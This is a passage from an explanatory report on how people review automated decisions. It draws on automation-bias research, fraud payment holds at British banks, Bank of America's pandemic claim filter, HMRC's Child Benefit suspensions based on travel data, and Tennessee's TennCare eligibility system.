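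These teams had little time, but they had information the algorithm lacked, colleagues to argue with and the freedom to ignore the score. An organisation that adopts the score without these conditions can't expect the same benefit.

Ordinary medical consultations provide some contrary evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a classifier could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. The paper presents this as strong evidence against copying. I am more cautious because the analysis did not plant errors, and if the chatbot and the physicians mostly agreed, copying would have changed the notes very little.

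Overriding an automated recommendation does not always improve the decision. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the JRC experiment, in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Some worked without AI, some saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a generic AI that favoured men and Germans. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who performed well, and most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Yet even when the AI graded one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

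Reviewers were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which discriminated. Without AI advice, they tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. Reviewers rejected the advice nearly half the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues interpret as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow algorithmic advice, rather than automation bias. But the generic AI's discrimination still affected their decisions.

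### Testing the usual remedies

The JRC experiment gives a reason to doubt explanations, a popular remedy. Its screens showed how much each characteristic, including gender, had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. The researchers had also told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it as readily as the fair one. Other results are mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. An explanation is useful if the reviewer can check it against something. "New payee" explains the flag on the rent payment, but it doesn't help the analyst decide whether the new payee is a landlord.

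The recent evidence for confidence scores is better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three language models of different families, so the traffic light was closer to a second opinion than to the system's own confidence. If all three models shared a mistake, a green light would presumably make it harder to catch.

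Training alone has not solved the problem. Every physician in the Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course, and the flawed advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the damage. Experience may not be enough either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from patient outcomes that contradicted an AI's suggestions. But the physicians had little other information about each patient and probably assumed that someone had already validated the system.

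A forced delay locks the decision button for a while to keep reviewers from hurrying. The pathology results suggest that extra time alone would improve accuracy only slightly. A 30-second lock on each of the bank's 10,890 daily flags would take up about 91 of the team's 240 working hours, and unless the analysts used the time to read the file, it would only lengthen the queue. A delay makes more sense for a few cases in which a mistake would be serious and the reviewer has something specific to check.

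Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the recommendation addresses anchoring, and the experiment that Columbia DBMI describes supports it. But people can also become attached to their own first answer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners assessed patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and could change their choice after seeing the AI's indication. The AI increased the number of correct choices, but the examiners disregarded correct indications in nearly 16% of cases. Judging first takes time, so a bank might reserve it for large payments or a random sample. It also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the recommendation.

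### Measuring whether review works

Managers can easily count how often reviewers agree with a system, but this is a poor measure of review quality. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 right and 100 wrong, and two teams review them.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 90 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
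| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 180 | 40 |

Both teams override 10% of recommendations. Team B removes most of the errors, while Team A leaves more than the 100 errors that would have occurred without review. A target for the override rate would make things worse, since Team A could meet it by rejecting every tenth case without reading any of them.

The useful measures are the two rates in the top rows: the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, *c*, and the share of right ones that they overturn, *d*. If a share *w* of recommendations is wrong, and each decision has only two possible answers, review reduces the number of errors only when

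*w* × *c* > (1 − *w*) × *d*.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the system were wrong more than a quarter of the time, and with a more accurate system, the reviewers would add more errors than they removed. This calculation counts all errors equally, so a deployer should also weight them by the harm they do. Reviewers who stop a few dangerous errors may be worth having even if they add several trivial ones.

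Calculating either rate requires knowing which recommendations were right. DWP's count of correct referrals doesn't show this, because it treats the reviewer's own decision as correct. A deployer could ask a second reviewer, who sees neither the recommendation nor the first decision, to judge a sample of accepted and overridden cases. It could also follow up on what happened to people afterwards, or add cases with known answers to the queue. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor the outcomes of assisted decisions, let reviewers justify their overrides and give them data on their own performance.

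The deployer also needs to compare decisions made with and without reviewers to find out whether the reviewers help. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* summarises research in which people working with AI rarely did better than the AI alone. Grimon and Mills estimated the opposite for child protection. An article in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, proposes that before an organisation relies on human oversight, randomised trials should test whether people can use good advice and correct bad advice.

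Known cases would add little to the bank's review work. If one in every hundred flags were a test, half of them frauds and half honest payments, the team would review about 270 of each kind in a five-day week. If the team caught 80% of the test frauds, the bank could estimate its catch rate to within about five percentage points. An individual analyst would see only about 27 test frauds in a month, so their estimated catch rate could be off by 15 points. The system owner could learn within a week whether the review works, but a month of results would be poor grounds for disciplining an analyst.

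## Fraud filters at banks and payment firms

Banks can hold a single payment, such as a tenant's £900 rent, or freeze an account so that no money moves in or out. A hold usually ends within days. A freeze can last for months, and the customer may never learn why.

### From a score to a held payment

Suppose the tenant banks in Britain. The filter scores the rent payment and holds it for a first analyst, who can release it or pass it to a specialist investigator. The bank decides which of them may lift the hold, but the law limits how long the hold can last. Since 30 October 2024, a bank has been able to delay an outgoing payment if, by the end of the next business day, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer and needs more time to question the customer or a third party, as Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains.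 *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British banks, says the delay can last no more than four business days.

A high score alone probably does not meet this test. The FCA wants "an objective factual foundation" for the suspicion and treats an unusual payment only as a reason to start asking questions. A large payment to a new payee is unusual, so the analyst needs to find further grounds for suspicion or release the payment.

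According to *Reforms to APP fraud regulation*, a summary by the law firm TLT, the bank must tell the tenant why it has delayed the payment and what it needs from them, unless that would be unlawful. It must also cover any interest and charges that the delay causes, which would include a late fee from the landlord. The FCA excludes wider losses, such as a missed investment, so a tenant who lost the flat to another applicant would probably get no compensation for that.

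Some firms asked the FCA what to do if, after four days, they still suspected fraud but had found no further evidence. The FCA replied that a delay does not change the existing conditions for refusing a payment. The bank therefore has to pay or find a proper ground for refusal. If its enquiries lead it to suspect the tenant instead of the supposed landlord, it no longer has to share its concerns with the tenant.

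### When the bank reports the customer

If the investigator suspects that the money comes from crime, Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 requires the bank to send a suspicious-activity report to the National Crime Agency. A bank that wants to release the money can ask the agency for a defence against a later charge of money laundering. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and if it doesn't reply in that time, the bank can treat that as consent. If it refuses, the bank must wait up to 31 more days, and a court can extend that period by as much as 186 days. During this time, nobody at the bank, including the analyst who first held the money, can release it without risking prosecution.

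| Stage | Who can end it | Time limit in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic hold and first review | The analyst, or a supervisor if the bank requires one | Reasonable grounds by the end of the next business day |
| Specialist investigation of an outgoing payment | The investigator | Four business days for the whole delay |
| Request to the National Crime Agency | The agency, by consenting or staying silent | Seven working days, then 31 days after a refusal, which a court can extend |
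| Account closure | The bank | 90 days' notice on newer contracts, two months on older ones, with exceptions |

The same Act makes it an offence for bank staff to reveal a report if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. American law bars a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it. Hiding the report from front-line staff is the simplest way to keep it secret. The customer then has to argue with someone who does not know the reason for the freeze and could not disclose it anyway. If a vendor built the model, the bank's own investigators may not know why the score was high either.

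Secrecy is justified when a warning would let a criminal move the money, but banks can easily use it in cases where it isn't. A customer who hears "we can't discuss this" cannot tell whether the bank has reported a suspected crime or hasn't yet looked at the case. The FCA treats the test for delaying a payment as separate from the duty to report suspected crime, so a delay does not automatically give the bank a reason to stay silent. A bank could tell every customer how long each stage can last and where to complain, without saying which stage their case has reached. A customer who wants the bank's reasons checked needs a body that can read the file in confidence, such as an ombudsman or a court.

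Customers have recently gained more protection when a bank closes their account. For contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, a British bank must give 90 days' notice, up from two months, and a detailed, specific explanation (Regulation Tomorrow, *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, 2025). The notice period has exceptions (Financial Institutions News, *Changes to payment services agreement termination rules agreed*, 2025). The new rules also exclude customers who opened their accounts before that date, presumably most customers for now.

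### Why a bank would rather hold the payment

Banks have a strong financial reason to hold suspicious payments. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tenant's landlord is a fraudster. If the bank releases the £900, it loses £45 on average, which is 10% of its £450 share of a refund. If it holds the payment while it investigates, it has a 90% chance of having to cover a late fee, which costs £18 on average if the fee is £20. Leaving aside staff time and the excess of up to £100 that a firm may deduct from a refund, the bank saves money by holding any such payment with more than about a 4% chance of being fraudulent. The FCA's "reasonable grounds" test presumably requires a stronger suspicion than that.

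The tenant might well prefer waiting two days to losing £900 and having to claim it back. But the calculation leaves out the lost flat, because the bank does not have to pay for it.

The refund rule seems to have reduced fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced it, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026). Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall equivalent to £73 million a year. Firms' yearly costs for prevention, claims handling and compliance rose by an estimated £44–56 million. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

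The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluation had no unaffected firms for comparison. Instead, it relied partly on fraud having fallen most at the firms with the worst records. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their transactions cut that rate by 52% to 94%. This fits the idea that liability changed their behaviour, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next anyway. Some of the fraud may also have moved to international payments, which the rule does not cover. Losses from scams involving these payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

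There is much less evidence about honest customers. Frontier Economics found that stronger controls had increased "payment friction", such as extra checks and holds, but saw limited evidence of serious wider harm. Its data on how the controls affected payments that customers start through other companies' apps came from a single provider and covered one year. This is weak evidence that banks rarely hold honest payments for too long.

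Public figures on the review queues are also poor. Software vendors commonly claim that at least nine in ten money-laundering alerts are false, but they sell products meant to reduce false alerts. Figures for alerts per analyst and minutes per alert also come mostly from vendors, or from assumptions like the six-minute review in the Pix simulation. By contrast, the PSR publishes regular figures on scam refunds. For example, PSR (2026) reports that firms rejected 3% of claims in the year to March 2026 because the customer had not taken enough care. A bank manager can therefore compare the firm with others on refunds, but has no similar comparison for legitimate payments held by mistake.

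Refund claims also go through a review queue, and firms apply the same rule very differently. Frontier Economics found that one firm rejected more than a quarter of claims for lack of care, while others rejected none for that reason. The PSR plans to consult formally on the policy in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive still sets a minimum notice of two months for closing an account. It requires banks to refund unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day, unless they suspect the customer of fraud and report this to the national authority. A replacement regulation, which EU negotiators politically agreed in November 2025, extends refunds to customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. Separate EU rules require instant euro payments to arrive within ten seconds, so software has to approve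 or refuse each one before an analyst could review it.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers transfers that the customer did not authorise. A bank has ten business days to investigate a claim. If it provisionally credits the money within that time, it can take 45 calendar days, or 90 for some kinds of transfer. The bank bears the burden of proving that the customer authorised the transfer. These deadlines apply to the claim for the stolen money but not to unfreezing an account, a gap that mattered a great deal for customers of Bank of America.

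### Bank of America's claim filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America issued prepaid cards that carried unemployment benefits for 12 American states. Thieves stole money from many of the cards, and cardholders asked the bank to refund it. At the same time, criminals who had obtained benefits by fraud filed false refund claims, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, acknowledges in *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*. The bank has called the wave of fraud "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history", according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*.

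Until September 2020, an investigation could include checking where the withdrawal was made, looking at cash-machine footage and contacting the cardholder. Claims surged that summer. CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) describes how the bank switched on 28 September to an automated filter with three indicators. If a claim met any of them, the bank denied it without further investigation and, for most of the next six months, also froze the account. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

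One indicator covered withdrawals that used the card's PIN. A claim about any cash-machine withdrawal therefore triggered an automatic denial, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025). For these claims, the filter rejected every honest cardholder along with the criminals, a false-positive rate of 100%.

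The bank used the filter to deny about 188,000 claims, wrongly in CFPB's view. On more than 11,000 California claims, it also took back money it had refunded after an investigation. Cardholders with frozen accounts went weeks or months without benefits, and some lost their homes or cars. CFPB found that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would get some cases wrong. An internal presentation had described detailed review of individual accounts as "unmanageable" at that volume.

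The denial letter invited cardholders to ask the bank to reconsider, but until December 2020 Californians received no letter saying their accounts were frozen. Those who phoned reached agents employed by vendors. Some agents told callers that California's Employment Development Department (EDD), the state agency that paid the benefits, had ordered the freeze, although the bank had ordered it itself.

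To unfreeze an account, cardholders generally had to prove their identity to EDD. The bank believed EDD was better placed to check, since it had decided who was eligible for benefits. But the bank had not told EDD about the filter in advance, and EDD was already overwhelmed. In July 2020, it had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, or one call per employee every 30 seconds of a 40-hour week. In August, it answered and resolved 1% of calls. Until March 2021, cardholders could bypass EDD only if a complaint of particular hardship, made through a politician, a lawyer or the media, reached the bank's executives.

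The four conditions for accountability were spread across these participants.

| Participant | Control | Knowledge | Authority | Duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank executives | Could stop or change the filter | Knew, or should have known, that it would make errors, but saw few individual cases | Yes | To regulators and courts |
| Teams that built the filter | Over its design | Knew the indicators, not the cardholders' circumstances | Worked under instruction | Mainly to their managers |
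| Vendors' call agents | Little | Often had wrong information | Some could accept claims, but they could not generally lift a freeze | Had to take the cardholder's call |
| EDD | Could confirm a cardholder's identity | Had no advance notice of the filter | Over eligibility, not the bank's denial of a claim | For benefits, not for the filter |
| Cardholder | None over the denial | Knew whether the withdrawal was theirs | None | Had to prove their identity |

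No reviewer appears in the table because no person reviewed a flagged claim before the bank denied it. The cardholder, who usually had the most important information, had the least ability to act on it. Someone could reverse the denial on reconsideration, but only after the cardholder had lost access to the money.

The bank as a whole met all four conditions. It controlled the filter, knew enough to foresee mistakes, could have changed course, and had a legal duty to investigate each claim. The accountability gap was in individual cases. A cardholder facing eviction in November 2020 had no case owner to call. The bank did not answer to the CFPB for the programme until July 2022, almost 22 months after it introduced the filter.

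In June 2021, a court injunction in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) barred the bank from considering its fraud filter's results when deciding Californian cardholders' claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later imposed a $100 million penalty and ordered compensation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined the bank another $125 million, according to the CFPB's summary, *Bank of America, N.A.*

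Regulators have since relaxed their oversight of such cases. The OCC has ended its order against Bank of America, Hill reported in June (*BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*, 2026). In a similar case over benefit cards, the CFPB ended its order against U.S. Bank in September 2025 and waived any alleged non-compliance (CFPB, *U.S. Bank National Association*).

In the continuing private lawsuit, Bank of America asked the court in June 2026 to break up the classes of cardholders suing it, arguing that new evidence of benefits fraud made a group trial impossible, according to Perera's *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes* (2026). In August, Judge Gonzalo Curiel allowed most claims by more than 100,000 Californians to proceed towards trial, according to Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026). The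 plaintiffs' lawyers write in Altshuler Berzon's *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026) that he found a genuine dispute over whether the bank had acted with "malice or oppression". A jury may still side with the bank on that point.

The CFPB's order forbids the bank from denying a claim or freezing one of these accounts "solely" because of an automated filter. The bank could easily meet that requirement alone by giving an analyst 79 seconds to confirm each denial. But the order also requires the bank to consider all the relevant information, let Californian cardholders verify their identity with the bank directly, and provide enough staff to do the work. These requirements cost more than adding a confirmation button, and they would have helped cardholders with honest claims.

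## Benefits checks and eligibility queues

Benefits agencies stop payments on suspicion, often that a claimant has moved or stopped qualifying without reporting it. Between August and October 2025, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had left the country. By July 2026, it had accepted that about 14,400 of them were entitled to the money.

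Bank of America's filter denied claims without anyone looking at them. HMRC had staff at every stage but still stopped payments it should have continued, mostly because it had moved one check from the start of the process to the end. The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

### What the travel records could show

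Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. In 2026–27 it pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may start paying for a newborn and hear nothing more from the family until the child is 16. If the family moves abroad and doesn't report it, the payments can continue for years. HMRC estimates that fraud and error in Child Benefit cost it £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of what it paid out, and unreported moves abroad are one of the main causes.

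The Home Office holds passenger details that airlines send before a flight. It can compare them with a list of claimants and tell HMRC who seems to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. But the details only show who planned to travel, so a family that cancels a holiday at the last minute can appear to have left and never come back. Because the matching used only flights, the same can happen to someone who flies out and returns by ferry, or who flies from Northern Ireland and comes home across the land border.

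The Home Office told HMRC that the records could not establish where a person lived and were only a starting point for enquiries. HMRC agreed and designed its pilot accordingly.

### The pilot

Between March and December 2024, HMRC tried the method on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC dropped 79 of them after basic checks, for example because the claimant had died or was a government employee posted abroad.

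Experienced compliance staff then searched Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, for evidence that the remaining claimants were still working in Britain. This takes some judgement, because a pension can look like a wage and a company director can be on a British payroll while living elsewhere. The staff cleared 527 people, about 12% of the matches. Those people kept their payments and presumably never knew that HMRC had checked them.

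HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and suspended their payments before asking for proof that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks, and took this as support for suspending first. But the other 39%, or 1,411 people, were entitled to the benefit and lost their payments for a time, even with HMRC's best safeguard in place.

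HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in incorrect payments, and projected that the full programme would save £14 for every £1 spent. The government usually expects such work to save at least £3 for every £1. The £14 figure counts only HMRC's own costs, so it leaves out any losses to entitled families whose payments are suspended.

### How the rollout lost its safeguard

In May 2025, HMRC's operations staff, analysts and policy staff held a workshop to plan the full rollout. HMRC had intended to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not yet available, so temporary staff would have to start the work. Attendees concluded that the payroll check was too difficult for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after HMRC had suspended the payment.

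The workshop also changed the letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, because HMRC needed more information to apply the Brexit withdrawal agreement. These claimants received 14 pages with over 70 questions, while everyone else received six pages. HMRC did not test the longer version and believes most claimants in the rollout received it.

Apparently nobody decided on the third change. In the pilot, the Home Office checked for absences over the previous 12 months, but in the rollout it looked back five years. HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had begun. One result was that HMRC questioned claims for children who had not been born when the parent was supposedly abroad.

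Moving the payroll check changed who goes without money while HMRC investigates, though it may have seemed minor because HMRC would still clear the same people eventually. For example, if a nurse cancels a trip to Spain and HMRC checks the payroll first, it sees her wages and her payments continue. If it checks the payroll last, it stops her payments and asks for bank statements, a school letter, a summary from her doctor and her return ticket, which she doesn't have because she never went. Weeks later, HMRC may clear her using a payroll record it already had. Australia's Robodebt scheme had put a similar burden on people accused of owing benefit debts.

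HMRC could have waited for the experienced staff, asked for evidence without suspending anyone's payments, or simplified the check, as it did once the problems became public. In late October it trained the new staff to do a shorter version, and by mid-November this had restored 5,327 people's payments. The shorter check was less reliable and favoured claimants, so it may have cleared some people who had left, but that seems a smaller mistake than suspending payments to thousands who hadn't.

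HMRC also expanded the new process before it had much evidence of how often the matches were wrong. It opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, then 1,438 in the week beginning 15 September alone. By the time it scaled up, it had closed only about 240 of the first 2,000.

In mid-October, HMRC realised from phone calls, press reports and MPs that something was wrong. It still opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, its busiest week. It paused new enquiries at the end of the month, leaving about 14,700 matches untouched. The claimants in those matches would probably have lost their payments too if HMRC had continued.

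### Who was in charge

Responsibility for the rollout was split between several groups. The Home Office supplied the matches and had warned about their limits, but it did not decide whose payments to stop. A cross-government board, co-chaired by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, reviewed whether sharing the data was lawful and proportionate. The board told the National Audit Office that its remit did not include detailed oversight of how HMRC used the matches.

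The board gave final approval in July 2025, two months after the workshop. It had the pilot's results, but HMRC had already decided to drop the payroll check from the start of the process and did not tell the board. The rules required HMRC to report variations during the pilot but not changes after it. The board says it would expect to hear about major changes, and it now asks organisations to declare them once a year.

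HMRC staff at the workshop "felt empowered" to make the changes themselves and did not consult the specialists who design letters for the public. An internal audit in December 2025 found that the programme had no Senior Responsible Owner (the official who answers for a government programme as a whole) and no committee responsible for approving the move from pilot to rollout. Nobody had formally assessed the risk of moving the check.

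A system owner could have used the pilot to make a rough estimate of the harm from moving the payroll check, which had cleared 527 of the 4,183 people who reached it. At that rate, moving it would cause about 3,000 additional wrongful suspensions in a rollout of 23,794. The real number was probably higher, since even the simplified check cleared 5,327. An official who had to sign off on 3,000 families losing money might have waited for the experienced staff.

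HMRC answered to Parliament fairly quickly. It changed the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, and its most senior official wrote to the Treasury Committee in November. But this did not give each family someone who could explain their suspension, and families had a formal right to ask HMRC to reconsider only after it had ended their benefit.

### A person suspended every payment

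HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end anyone's entitlement. Staff suspended payments manually, following guidance and allowing for circumstances such as a request for more time. They read any evidence a claimant sent before deciding whether to end the benefit.

There is no reason to doubt this, but it's not very reassuring. When staff suspended a payment, they had the results of a few basic checks and a travel match that HMRC knew was inconclusive. The most useful evidence was in the payroll system, which they were not yet supposed to consult. The process also called for a suspension whenever HMRC opened an enquiry. By Chiodo and colleagues' test, a step that always leads to the same result is not a real query, even if a person carries it out.

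Staff had more to judge in the later decision to end someone's benefit, but only if the claimant had replied. If the claimant did not reply in time, the default was to end the payments. "Ineligible" can therefore mean either that a family had moved abroad or that they had not replied in time. HMRC's published figures do not separate the two.

### Counting the people affected

The published totals differ because they use different dates and definitions. HMRC's own figures come from a letter to MPs by its chief executive, Marks (2026).

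| Source and date | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible as a share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office, April 2026 | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 | All 23,794 enquiries: 38% |
| HMRC, April 2026 | 14,100 | 9,500 | 100 | 23,700 closed cases: 40% |
| HMRC, 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 23,700 closed cases: 39% |

The auditors' and HMRC's April figures for ineligible claimants differ by about 500. The auditors treated 507 cases as open because HMRC had first found the claimant ineligible and then agreed to review the decision. HMRC seems to have counted these claimants as ineligible until it reversed its decision. By July its ineligible total had fallen by about 200 and its eligible total had risen by about 300, at least partly because some claimants had sent more evidence and been found eligible.

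A summary of the report on the National Audit Office website says that "over 8000" eligible claimants were suspended without warning. This appears to refer to the 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible through its enquiries. It omits the 5,327 whose payments HMRC had also suspended before clearing them through the belated payroll check. The two groups total 14,156, or 59% of everyone suspended, which is the better measure of how many people HMRC stopped paying and later cleared.

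Some of those 14,156 may not have been entitled. From late October, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and it thinks this explains why it found a smaller share of claimants ineligible than in the pilot. If so, the hurried start did harm twice, first by stopping honest claimants' payments and then by forcing HMRC to lower its standard of proof to restore them quickly.

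HMRC estimates gross savings of £60 million from the first rollout, less than half of the £128 million it had expected for the year. That is about £6,300 for each ineligible claimant, or more than four years of benefit for one child at the current rate. The estimate presumably includes payments HMRC would otherwise have made in later years, so it is not money already recovered.

HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but it could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average. It had finished 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left about 1,000 entitled people waiting for a final decision in the new year. Some told journalists about financial hardship and the stress of proving where they lived.

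By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each and roughly one person for every 280 whose payments were wrongly suspended. When asked about claimants' experience, HMRC points to the low levels of compensation and complaints. But people received compensation only if they could show financial loss or distress, and most were probably relieved to have their payments back and did not take it further. The number of phone calls gives a different impression, as HMRC had handled over 22,500 about the rollout by February, almost one for every enquiry.

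### The restart

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 in a different order. It now looks at payroll records first. If it still has doubts, it writes to the claimant, who has a month to reply before HMRC suspends the benefit. Claimants who don't reply get another month after the suspension before HMRC decides whether to end the benefit.

The initial letter is shorter, and claimants need two kinds of evidence instead of four. The Home Office now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys in its matching. HMRC has also excluded people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, after the first rollout went especially badly there. Of the 826 claimants it investigated in Northern Ireland, 744 (90%) were eligible.

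A group led by directors now oversees this work. HMRC at first limited itself to 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case. It raised the limit to 100 in April. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, so it must have been opening them much faster by the summer. It had closed only about 650 of them.

Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, according to Marks, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The first rollout's cases included 5,327 people whom the payroll check cleared, and HMRC now removes such people before it opens an enquiry. Without them, the first rollout's rate was about 51%. On these early figures, the payroll check accounts for all of the apparent improvement, and the pilot's 61% is still the best result.

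The new rate could rise, because ineligible cases tend to close late. In the first rollout, they made up 8% of closed cases in December and 41% by February. Even if the rate does not change, the new order keeps entitled families from losing money while HMRC asks questions, as long as they answer the first letter.

HMRC expects the programme to save less than the £350 million it forecast in 2024. To limit the shortfall, it is considering a longer search period for past absences, much like the change it made by accident in 2025. This time it proposes to exclude claims that began after the absence and to avoid investigating people twice over the same trip.

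### Tennessee's automated Medicaid decisions

Each American state runs its own Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people with low incomes. Tennessee's, called TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people. In 2019 it introduced the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), which the consulting firm Deloitte designed and built. TEDS could end someone's coverage without a person making the decision. It applies written rules rather than calculating a risk score, so one faulty rule can produce the same mistake in every case it covers.

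People who had lost coverage sued, and the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) found that TennCare had broken federal law. Many of the errors affected disabled people. Anyone who receives Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment for disabled and older people with little money, qualifies for TennCare automatically, and some former recipients keep their coverage under special income rules. TEDS did not reliably load the markers that identified those former recipients, so it could apply the wrong income limit and find them ineligible.

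Johnny Walker received SSI but lost his coverage under TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, in July 2019 after he did not answer a letter asking for more information. In August, his sister phoned to appeal and explained that he had TennCare because of his disability. TennCare closed the appeal as late, then rejected a new application, saying he did not fit any category. On 10 October, the Tennessee Justice Center, a non-profit legal group, told TennCare's general counsel in writing that he received SSI. TennCare recognised its error the next day. Someone at TennCare could have corrected the error all along, but his sister's call had not reached that person.

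### What TennCare's staff could correct

The roughly 400 call-centre staff worked for a contractor and could not decide eligibility. They could take appeals or applications, and were trained to suggest a new application to anyone who had missed the appeal deadline. One of them wrongly told DiJuana Davis that reapplying was her only option.

TennCare had merged Davis's family with another because both shared a case number in an older system. It then sent her letters to the wrong address and ended coverage for her and her five children when she did not reply. Davis had to miss an operation that TennCare had already approved. By the time it restored her coverage, she was pregnant and could not have the operation. The court found that having it on schedule would have spared her significant complications in the pregnancy.

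If a marker was missing, eligibility workers could search the underlying data for it. Until 2020 they had to do this for some categories, but they did not do it consistently. As late as 2023, a worker decided that Patrick Guyton was in the wrong category because his marker was not in the "normal place" on the system. A TennCare director testified that the worker should have looked elsewhere, but a worker has little reason to search further when the screen appears complete. This is the error of omission that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe.

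Appeals staff corrected the most cases. Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 appeals on time and resolved 74,629 of them, or 84%, in the person's favour without a hearing. Not all of these began with a TennCare mistake, since some people had probably just sent in missing papers. But with so many appeals succeeding, TennCare is likely to have wrongly removed many people who never appealed.

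TennCare also made it difficult to appeal. Its lawyers could close an appeal without a hearing if they saw no "valid factual dispute", so people had to identify what TennCare had got wrong, but the notices contained little to help them. Every notice stated that TennCare had considered the person for different kinds of coverage, even when TEDS had skipped the relevant category. More than 179,000 people received a notice that cited 95 pages of regulations instead of the rule that applied to them. TennCare also chose not to mention in these notices that people who sent their papers up to 90 days late could have their coverage restored and backdated.

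None of these workers could fix TEDS itself. Kimberly Hagan, TennCare's director of member services, had the final say on its design and still decides on updates. TennCare therefore had the system owner that HMRC lacked, but Hagan depended on complaints to find some of the faults. The court found that TennCare could not tell which families it had sorted wrongly and relied on them to appeal or reapply. Davis could hardly appeal, because the letter had gone to another address.

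### Who answered for the errors

The plaintiffs sued TennCare's director but not Deloitte (KFF Health News, *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors*, 2024). In a 2020 court filing, Hagan acknowledged "some design errors" in the system. KFF Health News attributes Davis's loss of coverage to missteps by both the state and Deloitte as they moved records into TEDS.

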